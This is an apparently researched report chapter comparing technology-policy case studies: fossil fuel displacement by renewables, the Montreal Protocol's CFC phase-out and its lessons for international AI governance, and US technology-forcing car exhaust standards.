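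## Fossil fuels after cheap renewables

Cheap solar panels were a means of limiting climate change, which requires people to burn less coal, oil and gas. A cheaper alternative does not guarantee that they will, so solar policy could have built an industry and still failed at its main purpose.

### Electricity, energy and emissions

Renewables have overtaken coal in electricity generation. They generated 33.8% of the world's electricity in 2025 and coal 33.0%, according to *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), an annual survey by the energy think tank Ember. Generation from low-carbon sources, which include nuclear power, grew by 887 terawatt-hours while demand grew by 849, so fossil generation fell by 38 terawatt-hours, or 0.2%. The fall was tiny, but 2025 was only the fifth year this century in which fossil generation did not rise, and the first in which it fell in both China and India.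 *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for 'first time ever'* (Lempriere, 2026) reports that Ember attributes the fall to the spread of clean power, whereas earlier falls came from economic crises and other one-off events.

Drago wrote that renewables are ["close to half of total electricity production"]. The true figure is about a third. Nuclear power supplies another 8.8%, bringing the low-carbon total to roughly 43%. Drago may have been thinking of capacity, the most that power stations could produce at any one moment. Renewables have a larger share of the world's capacity than of its electricity because solar panels generate less per gigawatt of capacity than coal plants do. A gigawatt of solar panels averaging 15% of its maximum generates about 1.3 terawatt-hours a year, while a gigawatt of coal plant running at half its maximum generates 4.4.

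Electricity makes up only around 22% of the energy that reaches final users. Most of the rest is fuel for vehicles, heating and industry, where fossil fuels still dominate. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts the fossil fuel share of the world's total energy supply at 86% in 2025. Use of every energy source rose that year, including coal, oil and gas, and carbon dioxide emissions from energy grew by 1.1%.

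The 86% figure exaggerates how much work remains. *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (Evans and Nam, 2026) explains that the review counts all the energy in coal, but only the electricity produced from wind and solar. Burning fossil fuels wastes about two-thirds of their energy as heat, so a solar farm that replaces a coal plant might add one unit to the review's total and remove three. This objection does not apply to absolute amounts. Coal use reached a record in 2025, and the effect on the climate depends on how much carbon people emit, whatever share of energy fossil fuels supply.

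Emissions may be close to their peak. In *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, the Global Carbon Project (2026), an international research group, projects that emissions from fossil fuels and cement will fall by 0.4% this year. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives a range from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise. Much of the expected fall comes from oil, because the war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz to tankers in late February. Coal emissions are still rising slightly. Solar, wind and electric vehicles now offset about two-thirds of the emissions that growing energy demand would otherwise add, so emissions would probably have risen again without the oil shock.

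The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, thinks emissions might have peaked in 2025 and renewables will become the largest source of energy in the early 2040s. But the agency still expects at least 2.4°C of warming this century (Evans, 2026, *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification*), and fossil fuel demand falls only slowly in four of its five scenarios (Beer, 2026, *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels*).

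### How much fossil fuel does clean energy displace?

Even while fossil fuel use was growing, clean energy may have kept it from growing faster. The sociologist Richard York tried to measure this displacement, the fall in use of a harmful technology caused by each added unit of its substitute. In *Do alternative energy sources displace fossil fuels?* (2012), he used data from up to 132 countries between 1960 and 2009 to test whether a country generated less fossil electricity per person when it generated more electricity from other sources. He controlled for the country's income, lasting differences between countries, and worldwide events such as oil shocks.

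The displacement coefficient would be −1 if each clean kilowatt-hour replaced a fossil one, and 0 if people used the clean power on top of the fossil power. York found −0.089, so it took about 11 kilowatt-hours of clean electricity to displace one from fossil fuels. For all energy, including transport and heating, the coefficient was between −0.128 and −0.219, depending on which other factors York controlled for. Nuclear power displaced the most fossil electricity, with a coefficient of −0.16 to −0.22, and hydropower displaced about half as much. Wind, solar and other new renewables had no detectable effect, but York warned that their potential was hard to judge because they supplied under 4% of non-fossil energy.

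York blamed the fossil fuel industry's political power and the infrastructure that countries had already built around fossil fuels. York argued that a carbon tax or another direct restriction would probably cut fossil fuel use much more than clean energy alone.

If the coefficient measures cause and effect, a country that builds a dam generating 100 units of electricity a year will cut fossil generation by only 9 units. Its total generation will rise by 91 units even though the country is no richer, which is strange but can happen where people were short of power. As the BBC's *Fossil fuels* pointed out when the study appeared, new renewables in poor countries often replace nothing, because they bring electricity to places that had none. Such a project does nothing to cut emissions, but that doesn't make it a failure.

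In rich countries, it is harder to believe that a dam creates nearly all of its own demand, and two other explanations seem likely. First, countries that adopt electric heating or air conditioning may need more power than their income suggests, and build both dams and coal plants to supply it. Clean and fossil power then grow together even if each dam makes one coal plant unnecessary. York added controls for urbanisation, manufacturing and the age of the population, which barely changed the result, but these would not capture every such difference. Second, York measured the power each country generated, not what it used. If a country sells hydropower to a neighbour that then burns less coal, York's data would show no displacement in the country with the dam. Clean power probably displaced more fossil power than York estimated, though the amount could still have been well below one for one.

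*Where are Fossil Fuels Displaced by Alternatives?* (Sikirica 2024) used more recent data, covering 146 countries up to 2021, and again found only partial displacement. Countries in the middle of the world economic hierarchy replaced fossil fuels faster on average than the richest ones, perhaps because rich countries have more fossil infrastructure to protect. But these data end before most of the solar boom. The world generated more than twice as much solar electricity in 2025 as in 2022.

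### Has there ever been an energy transition?

The French historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz argues in his book *More and More and More* that no energy transition has ever taken place, since people did not give up wood for coal, or coal for oil. Jacobin's *Another Energy Transition Is Possible* (2026) stresses that this is a stronger claim than many analysts' complaint that renewables have so far come on top of fossil fuels. In *There has never been a true 'transition' away from coal, oil*, Fressoz points out that in 2024 the world still got twice as much energy from wood as from nuclear power.

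Fressoz argues that new energy sources even increase demand for old ones. A review in the London Review of Books gives the example of cars, which run on oil but need roads, and in many places the concrete for those roads is made with coal. Long-run figures also fit Fressoz's account. According to Evans and Nam, fossil fuels supplied 91% of the world's energy in 1986, only about five percentage points more than in 2025.

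Critics answer that world totals hide changes in particular countries. Age of Transformation's *The Delusion of "No Energy Transition"* argues that Fressoz overlooks places where fossil fuel demand is collapsing as renewables expand, and that he wrongly assumes renewables will behave like earlier energy sources. National figures partly support this reply. *Global carbon budget* (2026), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, counts 40 economies that grew between 2016 and 2025 while significantly cutting their fossil emissions, up from 22 in the previous decade. But these 40 produce only 26% of the world's fossil emissions, and India's emissions are still growing fast, with a 4.4% rise projected for 2026.

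Fressoz is right that people rarely abandon a fuel just because a better one comes along. But for most of the history in the book, governments wanted and got more energy, and were not trying to reduce the total amount of wood or coal burned. We can therefore learn little from this history about what happens when governments tax the old fuel or close the plants that burn it. It does support York's view that supplying an alternative is not enough.

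So far, energy policy has slowed the growth of fossil fuels but has not yet produced a lasting fall in their use. This record supports Drago's claim that policy can create substitutes more than it supports the idea that governments can eliminate a harmful technology.

### How easily users switch

Whether a cheap substitute drives out its rival depends on how readily people will switch. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written ε. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, put it at the centre of a model with one clean and one dirty source of energy. (Daron Acemoglu is also one of the authors of *Power and Progress*.) If C and D are the amounts of clean and dirty energy that people use, and p is the price of clean energy divided by the price of dirty energy, then

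C / D = p^(−ε)

If the price of clean energy relative to dirty energy halves, the ratio of clean to dirty energy use rises by a factor of 2^ε, where ε is the elasticity of substitution between them. The factor is about 1.4 with an elasticity of 0.5 and 8 with an elasticity of 3.

Because the eightfold rise is in a ratio, dirty energy use can still grow if people use more energy in total. Suppose a country gets 80 of its 100 units of energy from fossil fuels, and the relative price of clean energy then halves. The table shows the fossil share afterwards and how much total energy use must grow before the country burns 80 units again. The last column assumes that total use grows by 1.7% a year, as the world's energy supply did in 2025.

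| Elasticity | Rise in clean use relative to dirty | New fossil share | Growth in total use that cancels the fall | Time until fossil use is back at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 74% | 8% | 5 years |
| 1 | 2-fold | 67% | 20% | 11 years |
| 3 | 8-fold | 33% | 140% | 52 years |

Something similar has happened worldwide. Over the past decade, wind and solar output grew fivefold, while coal use rose by 6%, oil use by 9% and gas use by 21%.

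The example treats growth in demand as separate from the price of clean energy, but cheap power can encourage people to use more. *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) models this for the data centres that run AI, which used 2% of the world's electricity in 2025 but accounted for 15% of that year's growth in demand. In the model, if more capable AI is valuable enough, a developer given extra renewable power uses it to build a larger system and keeps buying fossil power. If the gains from size diminish, the developer cares more about energy costs, and renewables can eventually supply all its power.

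### Why a lead sustains itself

So far prices have changed for no stated reason. Acemoglu and colleagues add scientists, who choose whether to improve clean or dirty technology and go where a successful invention would earn more. Three things affect that choice:

- Scientists build on what already exists, so an invention is worth more in the sector with the better technology.
- An invention also earns more in the sector with the larger market.
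- The backward sector's product is scarcer and sells at a higher price, which pulls scientists the other way.

When the two kinds of energy are substitutes (ε above 1), the first two effects outweigh the third. Fossil technology starts ahead, so every scientist works on it, which puts it further ahead. Clean technology never improves, and pollution eventually causes an environmental disaster.

In the model, the reward for clean research relative to dirty research is roughly

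(A_c / A_d)^((1 − α)(ε − 1))

where A_c and A_d are the productivity of clean and dirty technology, and α measures how much energy production relies on machines as opposed to labour. This assumes that research is equally likely to succeed in either sector. Suppose that α is one third, ε is 3, and dirty technology is twice as productive. The exponent is then 4/3, and (1/2)^(4/3) is about 0.4. A scientist earns only 40% as much from a clean invention, so a government would have to add a subsidy of about 150% to the profits from clean inventions to make scientists switch.

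Once researchers switch to clean technology, dirty technology stops improving. If clean technology then improves by 2% a year, it catches up after 35 years. From then on, clean research is more profitable even without the subsidy, so the government can end it. If dirty technology improves by 2% a year before the switch, each year of delay adds another year of subsidy.

What happens to dirty energy after the switch depends on the elasticity:

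1. **Strong substitutes.** If ε is at least 1/(1 − α), which is 1.5 in this example, dirty use stops growing in the long run. With ε at 3 it eventually halves each time clean technology doubles in productivity. A temporary subsidy is enough to avert disaster, provided the environment is not already too badly damaged.
2. **Weak substitutes.** If ε is between 1 and 1.5, scientists still stay with clean technology, but dirty use keeps rising. Better clean technology makes the whole economy richer, and a richer economy buys more of both. With ε at 1.2 and clean technology improving by 2% a year, dirty use grows by about 0.4% a year, so the government has to intervene permanently.
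3. **Complements.** If ε is below 1, people need the two together, as a car needs both an engine and wheels. Scientists then work on whichever technology is behind, so clean technology catches up unaided. But the economy cannot keep growing without more dirty energy, and the only way to avert disaster is to end growth.

For the strong case, Acemoglu and colleagues recommend combining a carbon tax with research subsidies. The tax reduces pollution now, while the subsidies shift scientists to clean technology. A tax alone could do both, but it would have to be so high that it caused unnecessary economic damage.

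They expect clean and fossil energy to be strong substitutes if people can store and transport renewable power efficiently. Solar power at noon is a poor replacement for coal power at midnight, so batteries raise the elasticity of substitution. According to Ember, battery costs fell by 20% in 2024 and a further 45% in 2025. Batteries installed worldwide in 2025 could move 14% of that year's new solar output to other times of day, and over 50% in Chile and Australia. But no single elasticity describes the whole energy system. An airline cannot run its present fleet on solar power at any price, so cheap panels do much less to displace jet fuel than to displace coal.

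The model simplifies in other ways. Its basic version assumes that research in one sector does not help the other, though solar manufacturers learned a lot from the chip industry. It also assumes a single government that never revises its plans.

### When a government changes its mind

In 2022 the US Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which offered generous tax credits for clean energy. But in July 2025 President Donald Trump signed a law that ended the credits for new wind and solar plants unless developers started construction within a year or finished by the end of 2027. Bauer and Wagner write that the administration is also trying to block renewable projects that make economic sense.

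This should test whether clean energy still needs political support once it is cheap, but it is too early for a clear result. American coal use rose by 10% in 2025, and the country accounted for more than a third of the growth in the world's energy emissions. However, the Energy Institute attributes the return to coal to a 50% jump in the price of natural gas. The Global Carbon Project also mentions cold weather, and it projects that American emissions will fall by 1.3% in 2026. Developers could also still get the tax credits during most of this period, so the effect of losing them should be easier to see from 2028.

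The reversal has not stopped solar power from growing outside the United States. World solar output grew by 30% in 2025, its fastest rate in eight years. China accounted for more than half of the increase, and India installed more solar capacity than the United States for the first time. A cheap technology with backers in many countries can evidently keep growing after losing one of them.

Low cost protects renewables less against an actively hostile government than against the loss of subsidies. When a subsidy ends, developers can still build projects that are profitable without it, but if officials refuse a permit for an offshore wind farm, it can't be built, however cheap its electricity would have been. The claim that temporary support is enough therefore holds only if later governments are at least neutral.

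Concern about energy security may keep some governments supporting renewables even if they lose interest in the climate. Fatih Birol, who heads the IEA, told Carbon Brief that the Hormuz crisis is "turbocharging" the switch to electricity, and Evans reports that many countries now see the switch as a way to protect themselves. But concern about energy security can also favour fossil fuels. In the Energy Institute's review, the consultancy KPMG notes that the United States is meeting its growing demand with its own oil, gas and coal, and that China is stockpiling fossil fuels as insurance while building renewables faster than any other country.

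## The ozone treaty: phasing out CFCs

Energy policy mostly made clean alternatives cheaper and left fossil fuels on sale. For ozone-destroying chemicals, governments instead set dates for cutting production before replacements for many uses were ready.

### How CFCs came under suspicion

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are molecules that contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Refrigerator makers began using them in 1928 to replace coolants that were poisonous or flammable. CFCs were neither, and they were cheap, so manufacturers later used them in foam, air conditioners and spray cans, and to clean microchips.

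In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were destroying ozone in the stratosphere. The molecules are stable enough to drift up there intact, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms that destroy ozone. The ozone layer blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, so a thinner layer would mean more skin cancer and cataracts, and probably poorer harvests and fisheries.

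The first restrictions cost very little. In 1977 the US Congress voted to ban CFCs from spray cans by the following year, and Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries passed similar bans. Pump sprays and roll-on deodorants did the same job. The chemical company DuPont removed CFCs from its own sprays to protect its image, according to *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023). CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration and foam. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in 1980 to freeze the remaining uses, industry blocked the plan.

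In 1985 scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica, which became known as the ozone hole. Governments signed the Vienna Convention the same year. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* describes the convention as a stepping stone that committed countries to cooperate on future measures but did not require any cuts.

The American negotiator Richard Benedick recalled that the talks on cutting CFCs could have failed right up to the last minute. President Ronald Reagan, who had twice had skin cancer removed, unexpectedly overruled his administration and approved the deal. Britain, the main European opponent, had just handed over the presidency of the European Community, which left Germany, Denmark and Belgium to lead for Europe. Countries adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Governments acted on a strong suspicion,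 since scientists did not establish that CFCs caused the ozone hole until March 1988.

### The parts of the treaty

The 1987 treaty required a 50% cut in CFCs by 1998. Members tightened it in London in 1990 and in Copenhagen in 1992, agreeing on a complete ban and adding more chemicals. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person got later deadlines. Expert panels advise members on whether to go further. One assesses the state of the ozone layer every four years, and another reviews alternatives to the controlled substances.

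Under the treaty, members also limited trade with nonmembers in CFCs and products containing them, and threatened to stop buying goods that nonmembers made using CFCs.

A simple example shows why a treaty like this needs trade limits. Suppose that each of ten equal countries can cut its emissions at a cost of 4, and that each country's cut is worth 1 to each of the ten. If everyone cuts, each country gains 10 and pays 4, for a net gain of 6. But a country that stays out while the other nine cut gains 9 and pays nothing, so every country would rather let the others cut.

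Now suppose an outsider also loses 0.5 for each member that stops trading with it. With nine members, staying out is worth 9 − 4.5 = 4.5, less than the 6 from joining, so the tenth country joins. The tipping point is six members, when staying out (6 − 3) and joining (7 − 4) are both worth 3. Once a seventh country joins, all the others want to follow. The example leaves out the losses to members from giving up trade with outsiders, which matter most when there are few members.

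Poorer countries also received money. China and India were industrialising and doubted that they should give up cheap refrigerants to solve a problem that rich countries had caused. In 1990 members set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries to switch. Third Bit's *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) credits the fund with doing more than any other part of the treaty, whereas the economist Scott Barrett has argued that the trade limits solved the enforcement problem. Their effects are hard to separate because both applied to the same countries at the same time. The fund is cheap by the standards of energy policy. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for the next three years, almost half of it unspent money from earlier years.

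### Were the substitutes ready?

According to a popular account, the treaty succeeded because industry already had replacements. For example, *The success and failure of the Montreal Protocol*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that DuPont opposed regulation until substitutes were available, then pushed for it because the company was well placed to sell them.

DuPont made about half of the CFCs sold in the United States. In the late 1970s some manufacturers began research on substitutes, but they stopped around 1981, when they expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of new regulation. In 1986 DuPont endorsed international limits. In March 1988, days after scientists had tied the ozone hole to CFCs, DuPont announced that it would stop making them.

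Either a secret breakthrough or DuPont's finances would explain this change of position. CFCs brought in only 2.2% of the company's revenue in 1986, so it could afford to lose them. A worldwide limit would also apply to its competitors and create a market for substitutes that were too expensive to sell while CFCs were legal.

Dugoua tested the popular account with American patents and scientific articles. The study tracks 14 molecules that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs, and counts how many documents mentioned them each year. For comparison, it uses 28 hazardous air pollutants that also have many industrial uses but have nothing to do with ozone. Mentions of the two groups followed similar trends before 1987.

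| | Patents, 1988–1992 | Articles, 1988–1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly average per substitute before the treaty | 5.4 | 2.2 |
| Extra per substitute per year, compared with the 28 pollutants | 21 (almost 400%) | 13 (576%) |
| Extra per year for all 14 together, compared with a weighted mix of pollutants | 84 (135%) | 49 (177%) |

The last row is the safer estimate because it counts each document once. About two in five of the patents mention more than one substitute, and the first method counts those patents more than once. Even on the lower figures, research on substitutes more than doubled.

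Dugoua's monthly counts show that patenting on CFC substitutes rose gradually after the treaty was signed. If firms had been hiding finished substitutes, they should have rushed to patent them immediately, before a competitor did. Of the 566 organisations that filed patents on the substitutes after 1987, 87% had never done so before. Within weeks of the signing, though, DuPont and its rival Allied filed some patents that later inventors cited heavily, so these two firms probably had a head start.

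It is less certain that the treaty itself caused the increase in patenting. The proof that CFCs caused the ozone hole came six months after the signing, and patenting did not clearly rise until 1989. Dugoua shows that consumer pressure was probably not the main reason, because patents also rose for substitutes that consumers never came across, such as industrial cleaning fluids. But even without the treaty, the proof might have led individual governments to ban CFCs, and firms might have started research in anticipation. Dugoua's estimate also includes the effects of later amendments and national laws, so it measures the effect of ozone policy as a whole.

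Chemists had known since the 1930s that replacing some of the chlorine in a CFC with hydrogen gives a similar molecule. Factories already made one of these, HCFC-22, in large quantities, though its toxicity limited its uses. Recycling CFCs and using them more carefully made the first cuts easy. But firms still had to find cheap ways to make the other substitutes, test whether they were safe, and redesign equipment to use them. Patents on HFC-134a, one of the most promising substitutes, rose from about one a year before the treaty to about 30 a year by the end of the decade.

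This also helps to answer an old objection to environmental treaties. Barrett's theory predicts that many countries will sign only when cuts are so cheap that they would have made them anyway. Dugoua replies that the first cuts can make later ones cheaper. In the ten-country example, suppose that research prompted by the first round of cuts reduces each country's cost for the second from 4 to 0.8. A country gains 1 from its own cut, so it would then make the second cut even if no other country did. Governments tried and failed to agree on a full ban in 1987, but agreed on one a few years later.

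### What happened to the ozone layer

Production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade. The UN's Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, puts the phase-out of all ozone-depleting substances at 99.5%. The substitutes replaced CFCs because the law removed CFCs from the market, whereas clean electricity has often added to fossil power instead of replacing it.

Ozone recovers slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades. The World Meteorological Organization reports in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole appeared. According to the UN's 2022 assessment, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and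 2040 elsewhere. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The hole varies a great deal with the weather. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst, 36.7 million tonnes of ozone were missing, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010. But the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in area since satellite records began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of cold winds around Antarctica, and notes that ozone levels inside the hole were still higher than in the worst years of the early 2000s.

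### Catching the CFC-11 violation

Countries reported that they had ended CFC production for ordinary uses by 2010. But in 2018 atmospheric scientists announced that worldwide emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, had been rising since about 2012, apparently because someone was making it again.

Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, found where much of the increase came from. They used measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, two stations downwind of China that pick up polluted air from the mainland. They then used computer models and weather data to simulate how that air had travelled, as they explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. The results pointed to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, where emissions in 2014–2017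 were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher than before. This was at least 40–60% of the global increase, by the figures in Chemistry World's *China identified as source of unexpected rise in CFC emissions*.

Atmospheric measurements could not show which industry was responsible for the CFC-11 emissions. The Environmental Investigation Agency investigated on the ground in 2018 and found widespread illegal use by Chinese foam makers, according to its *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. Chinese authorities closed some illegal factories, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*, and global emissions fell sharply in 2018 and 2019.

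The treaty survived a serious violation, but nobody announced the problem for about six years, and part of the increase in CFC-11 emissions remains unexplained. Emissions of at least one other gas are also hard to reconcile with the official reports. The treaty lets factories make CFCs as ingredients for other chemicals, provided the factories use up all of the CFCs. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* points to growing undeclared production.

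### Replacements that warmed the climate

Many manufacturers eventually replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do not destroy ozone. But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. By 2016 their use was growing by 10–15% a year, partly because more people were buying air conditioners. That year the treaty's members adopted the Kigali Amendment, under which most rich countries must cut HFCs by 85% by 2036 and most developing countries by 80% by 2045.

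The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that 175 of the treaty's 198 members have ratified the amendment and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. Without the amendment, annual emissions would have almost tripled between 2020 and 2050. The secretariat expects the cuts to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

CFCs were a safer substitute for poisonous refrigerants, so this industry has twice solved one problem and created another. That doesn't make the switch to HFCs a mistake, since CFCs also warm the climate. But it is a warning for differential technology development, which depends on people knowing which technology is safer. They were right that HFCs were safer for the ozone layer, but had to deal with the warming later. They could do so because the treaty already had the panels, the fund and a procedure for amendments.

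### The treaty as a model for AI

Several people have suggested the treaty as a model for AI. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes an international consortium to oversee advanced AI and cites the phase-out as a precedent. In *From Ozone to AI*, the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns for safer technology, uses the phase-out to argue that the course of technology is not fixed. The Center also summarises the atmospheric scientist Susan Solomon's view that people act when a crisis is personal, perceptible and practical to solve.

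*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the conditions that made the treaty work: clear scientific consensus on the risk, alternative technologies, and economic help for countries that would otherwise lose out. The first condition is too strict, because governments agreed to a 50% cut before they had proof that CFCs caused the ozone hole, and to a full ban afterwards. If AI followed the same pattern, governments could start with modest binding limits while experts still disagreed about the danger. Those limits would lead to later progress only if companies could respond by inventing safer systems, as chemical firms invented ways to make HFCs.

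CFCs were easier to regulate because a handful of large companies made most of them. Few companies build the most advanced AI, and the chips it needs come from a small number of factories. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes measures similar to the ozone treaty's trade limits. Members of an AI agreement would deny high-end chips to non-members and offer technical support to countries that join. But being unable to buy chips gives a country a strong reason to make its own, while there was little reason to build up a CFC industry in response to the ozone treaty's trade limits.

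The number of AI developers may also grow. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) warns that dangerous capabilities may need less computing power over time, which would put them within reach of more people. It suggests estimating an "enforcement breaking point" for each policy, the level of computing power at which the policy stops working. Illegal CFC production was a mild version of this problem, since the chemistry was well known and the offenders did not need to be large companies.

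DuPont could give up CFCs because they made up a small share of its revenue and it could sell their replacements. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable source of revenue outside AI, so a strict limit on advanced AI would threaten their survival. DuPont also wanted rules that bound its rivals, and that motive is more likely to apply to AI companies. A company that is worried about AI but afraid of falling behind has a similar reason to want limits on everyone.

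The largest difference between CFCs and AI is that CFCs can be measured from a distance. Rigby and colleagues could detect CFC-11 from China without its permission because the wind carried the gas abroad. An AI system gives off nothing comparable, so inspectors would need access to data centres or reliable reports from chips. Even then they would be measuring computing power, which is only a rough guide to danger. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* recommends studying the ozone campaign, but says that nobody can measure AI risks objectively and that safe AI is unlikely ever to be cheaper than unsafe AI.

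Late detection could also matter more for AI. Six years of illegal CFC-11 did limited damage, which fits Bostrom's point about imperfect bans. But taking as long to detect an AI violation could be disastrous if a single violation could cause a catastrophe.

### CFCs and the five questions

People could identify the harm from CFCs long before they had measured it, and by 1987 they could easily compare it with the cost of cutting CFCs. An EPA study that year found that the benefits of cuts, mostly from avoided cancers, far exceeded the cost to industry. The United States therefore had a reason to act even if other countries did not.

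A partial substitute for CFCs existed when the treaty began. Both sides of the argument over steering can cite this case, because the substitute molecules were already known, as Mechanize would expect, and policy helped turn them into products, as Drago would expect. Once these products were on sale, buyers had little reason to care which gas was in a refrigerator, so the elasticity of substitution was high.

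Breaking the ozone treaty brought little reward. Foam makers could save money by using illegal CFC-11, but no country could gain a decisive economic or military advantage from it. The treaty is therefore good evidence that trade limits and payments can sustain an agreement when violators have little to gain, but it is a weak test of Barnett and colleagues' prediction about technologies that make their owners powerful.

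Compliance with the treaty was measurable, but the measurements need continued funding. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that the WMO has warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing. In November 2026 the treaty's members discussed new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions, mainly in the global South, but could not agree on how to run them.

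The treaty was signed 13 years after the first warning, and CFC production reportedly ended 23 years after that. If the 2022 forecast is right, the ozone layer over Antarctica will recover 79 years after the signing. The damage built up slowly, so governments had time to start with a partial cut and correct their mistakes.

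## Car exhaust: standards set before the technology existed

In 1970, the US Congress set exhaust limits that no car on the market could meet. The Clean Air Act required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) by 1975, and 90% less nitrogen oxides by 1976. Carbon monoxide is poisonous, and the other two react in sunlight to form smog. Economists call this kind of law a technology-forcing standard, meaning a legal limit that no existing technology can meet when lawmakers pass it.

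Carmakers had little reason to clean up exhaust on their own, because a buyer who paid for a cleaner car would share the benefit with the whole city. Phil Myers, president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, wrote in 1970 that no individual consumer would voluntarily pay extra for emission controls (Johnson, 2016, *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*). A year earlier, Charles Heinen, who ran emission control at Chrysler, had told the same society that the industry had already done its job. He argued that people in Los Angeles lived at least as long as other Americans, and that going further would cost $10 billion. The Ford executive Lee Iacocca and others warned that the 90% cut "could prevent continued production of automobiles".

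The act left the choice of technology to the carmakers. Honda designed an engine that burned fuel more cleanly and needed no device in the exhaust pipe, while most other companies settled on the catalytic converter. This kind of rule is called a performance standard. A technology standard instead names the device that firms must use and gives them little reason to improve on it.

### How the deadlines slipped

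If every large manufacturer misses a technology-forcing deadline, the government must either back down or stop them from selling cars. Congress therefore let the EPA postpone the 1975 limits once, for one year, if companies had tried in good faith and the technology was not available. Volvo applied in March 1972, and four American firms soon followed. The EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, rejected all the applications.

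The American firms sued, and in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back to the EPA. The court reasoned that wrongly refusing a delay could badly damage the economy, whereas wrongly granting one would do less harm. The EPA also struggled to find out what was feasible, because a 1969 legal settlement barred carmakers from sharing research on emission controls. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes the result as an information vacuum.

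Ruckelshaus then granted the delay but set temporary limits. The U.S. Senate's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973) reprints the ruling. California bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, and its limits were strict enough to require converters on every new car sold there. Elsewhere, most models could pass without one. Carmakers would learn to mass-produce converters for one state before fitting them everywhere. Ford and General Motors had proposed something similar, while Chrysler predicted that many converters would fail in customers' cars.

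| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| Federal limit, 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Federal limit, 1975, after the delay | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| California limit, 1975, after the delay | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Original limits for 1975–76 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Federal limit, 1981 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

In June 1975 President Gerald Ford asked Congress to freeze the limits until 1981 (White House, *Press Conference of Frank Zarb*, 1975). In 1977 Congress moved the hydrocarbon deadline to 1980 and the other two to 1981, and relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides. By Johnson's figures, that limit did not fall below the original 0.4 grams until 2001, 25 years after the first deadline.

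The act failed to meet its own timetable, but even the weakened federal limits for 1975 roughly halved the amount of two pollutants that a new car could emit, compared with 1974. Gerard and Lave (2007) argue in *Experiments in technology forcing* that how governments implement these standards strongly affects the technology that results. The California compromise is a good example, because the threat to keep one unprepared company out of the state was credible, while few people would have believed a threat to shut down the whole American car industry.

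### The catalytic converter and leaded petrol

A catalytic converter is a canister in a car's exhaust pipe. It contains a metal such as platinum, which speeds up chemical reactions in the hot gas. The converters in 1975 models turned carbon monoxide into carbon dioxide, and hydrocarbons into carbon dioxide and water.

Nitrogen oxides were harder to remove. They form when fuel burns very hot, and in the 1960s engineers had raised engine temperatures to burn more of the hydrocarbons. Lowering the temperature again risked increasing hydrocarbon emissions. Three-way converters, which most new cars had by 1981, also break nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and oxygen. They need a precise mixture of air and fuel, so carmakers added an oxygen sensor and a computer to keep adjusting it. *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007)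 cites an EPA estimate that the equipment for a 90% cut added about $746 to the cost of a car.

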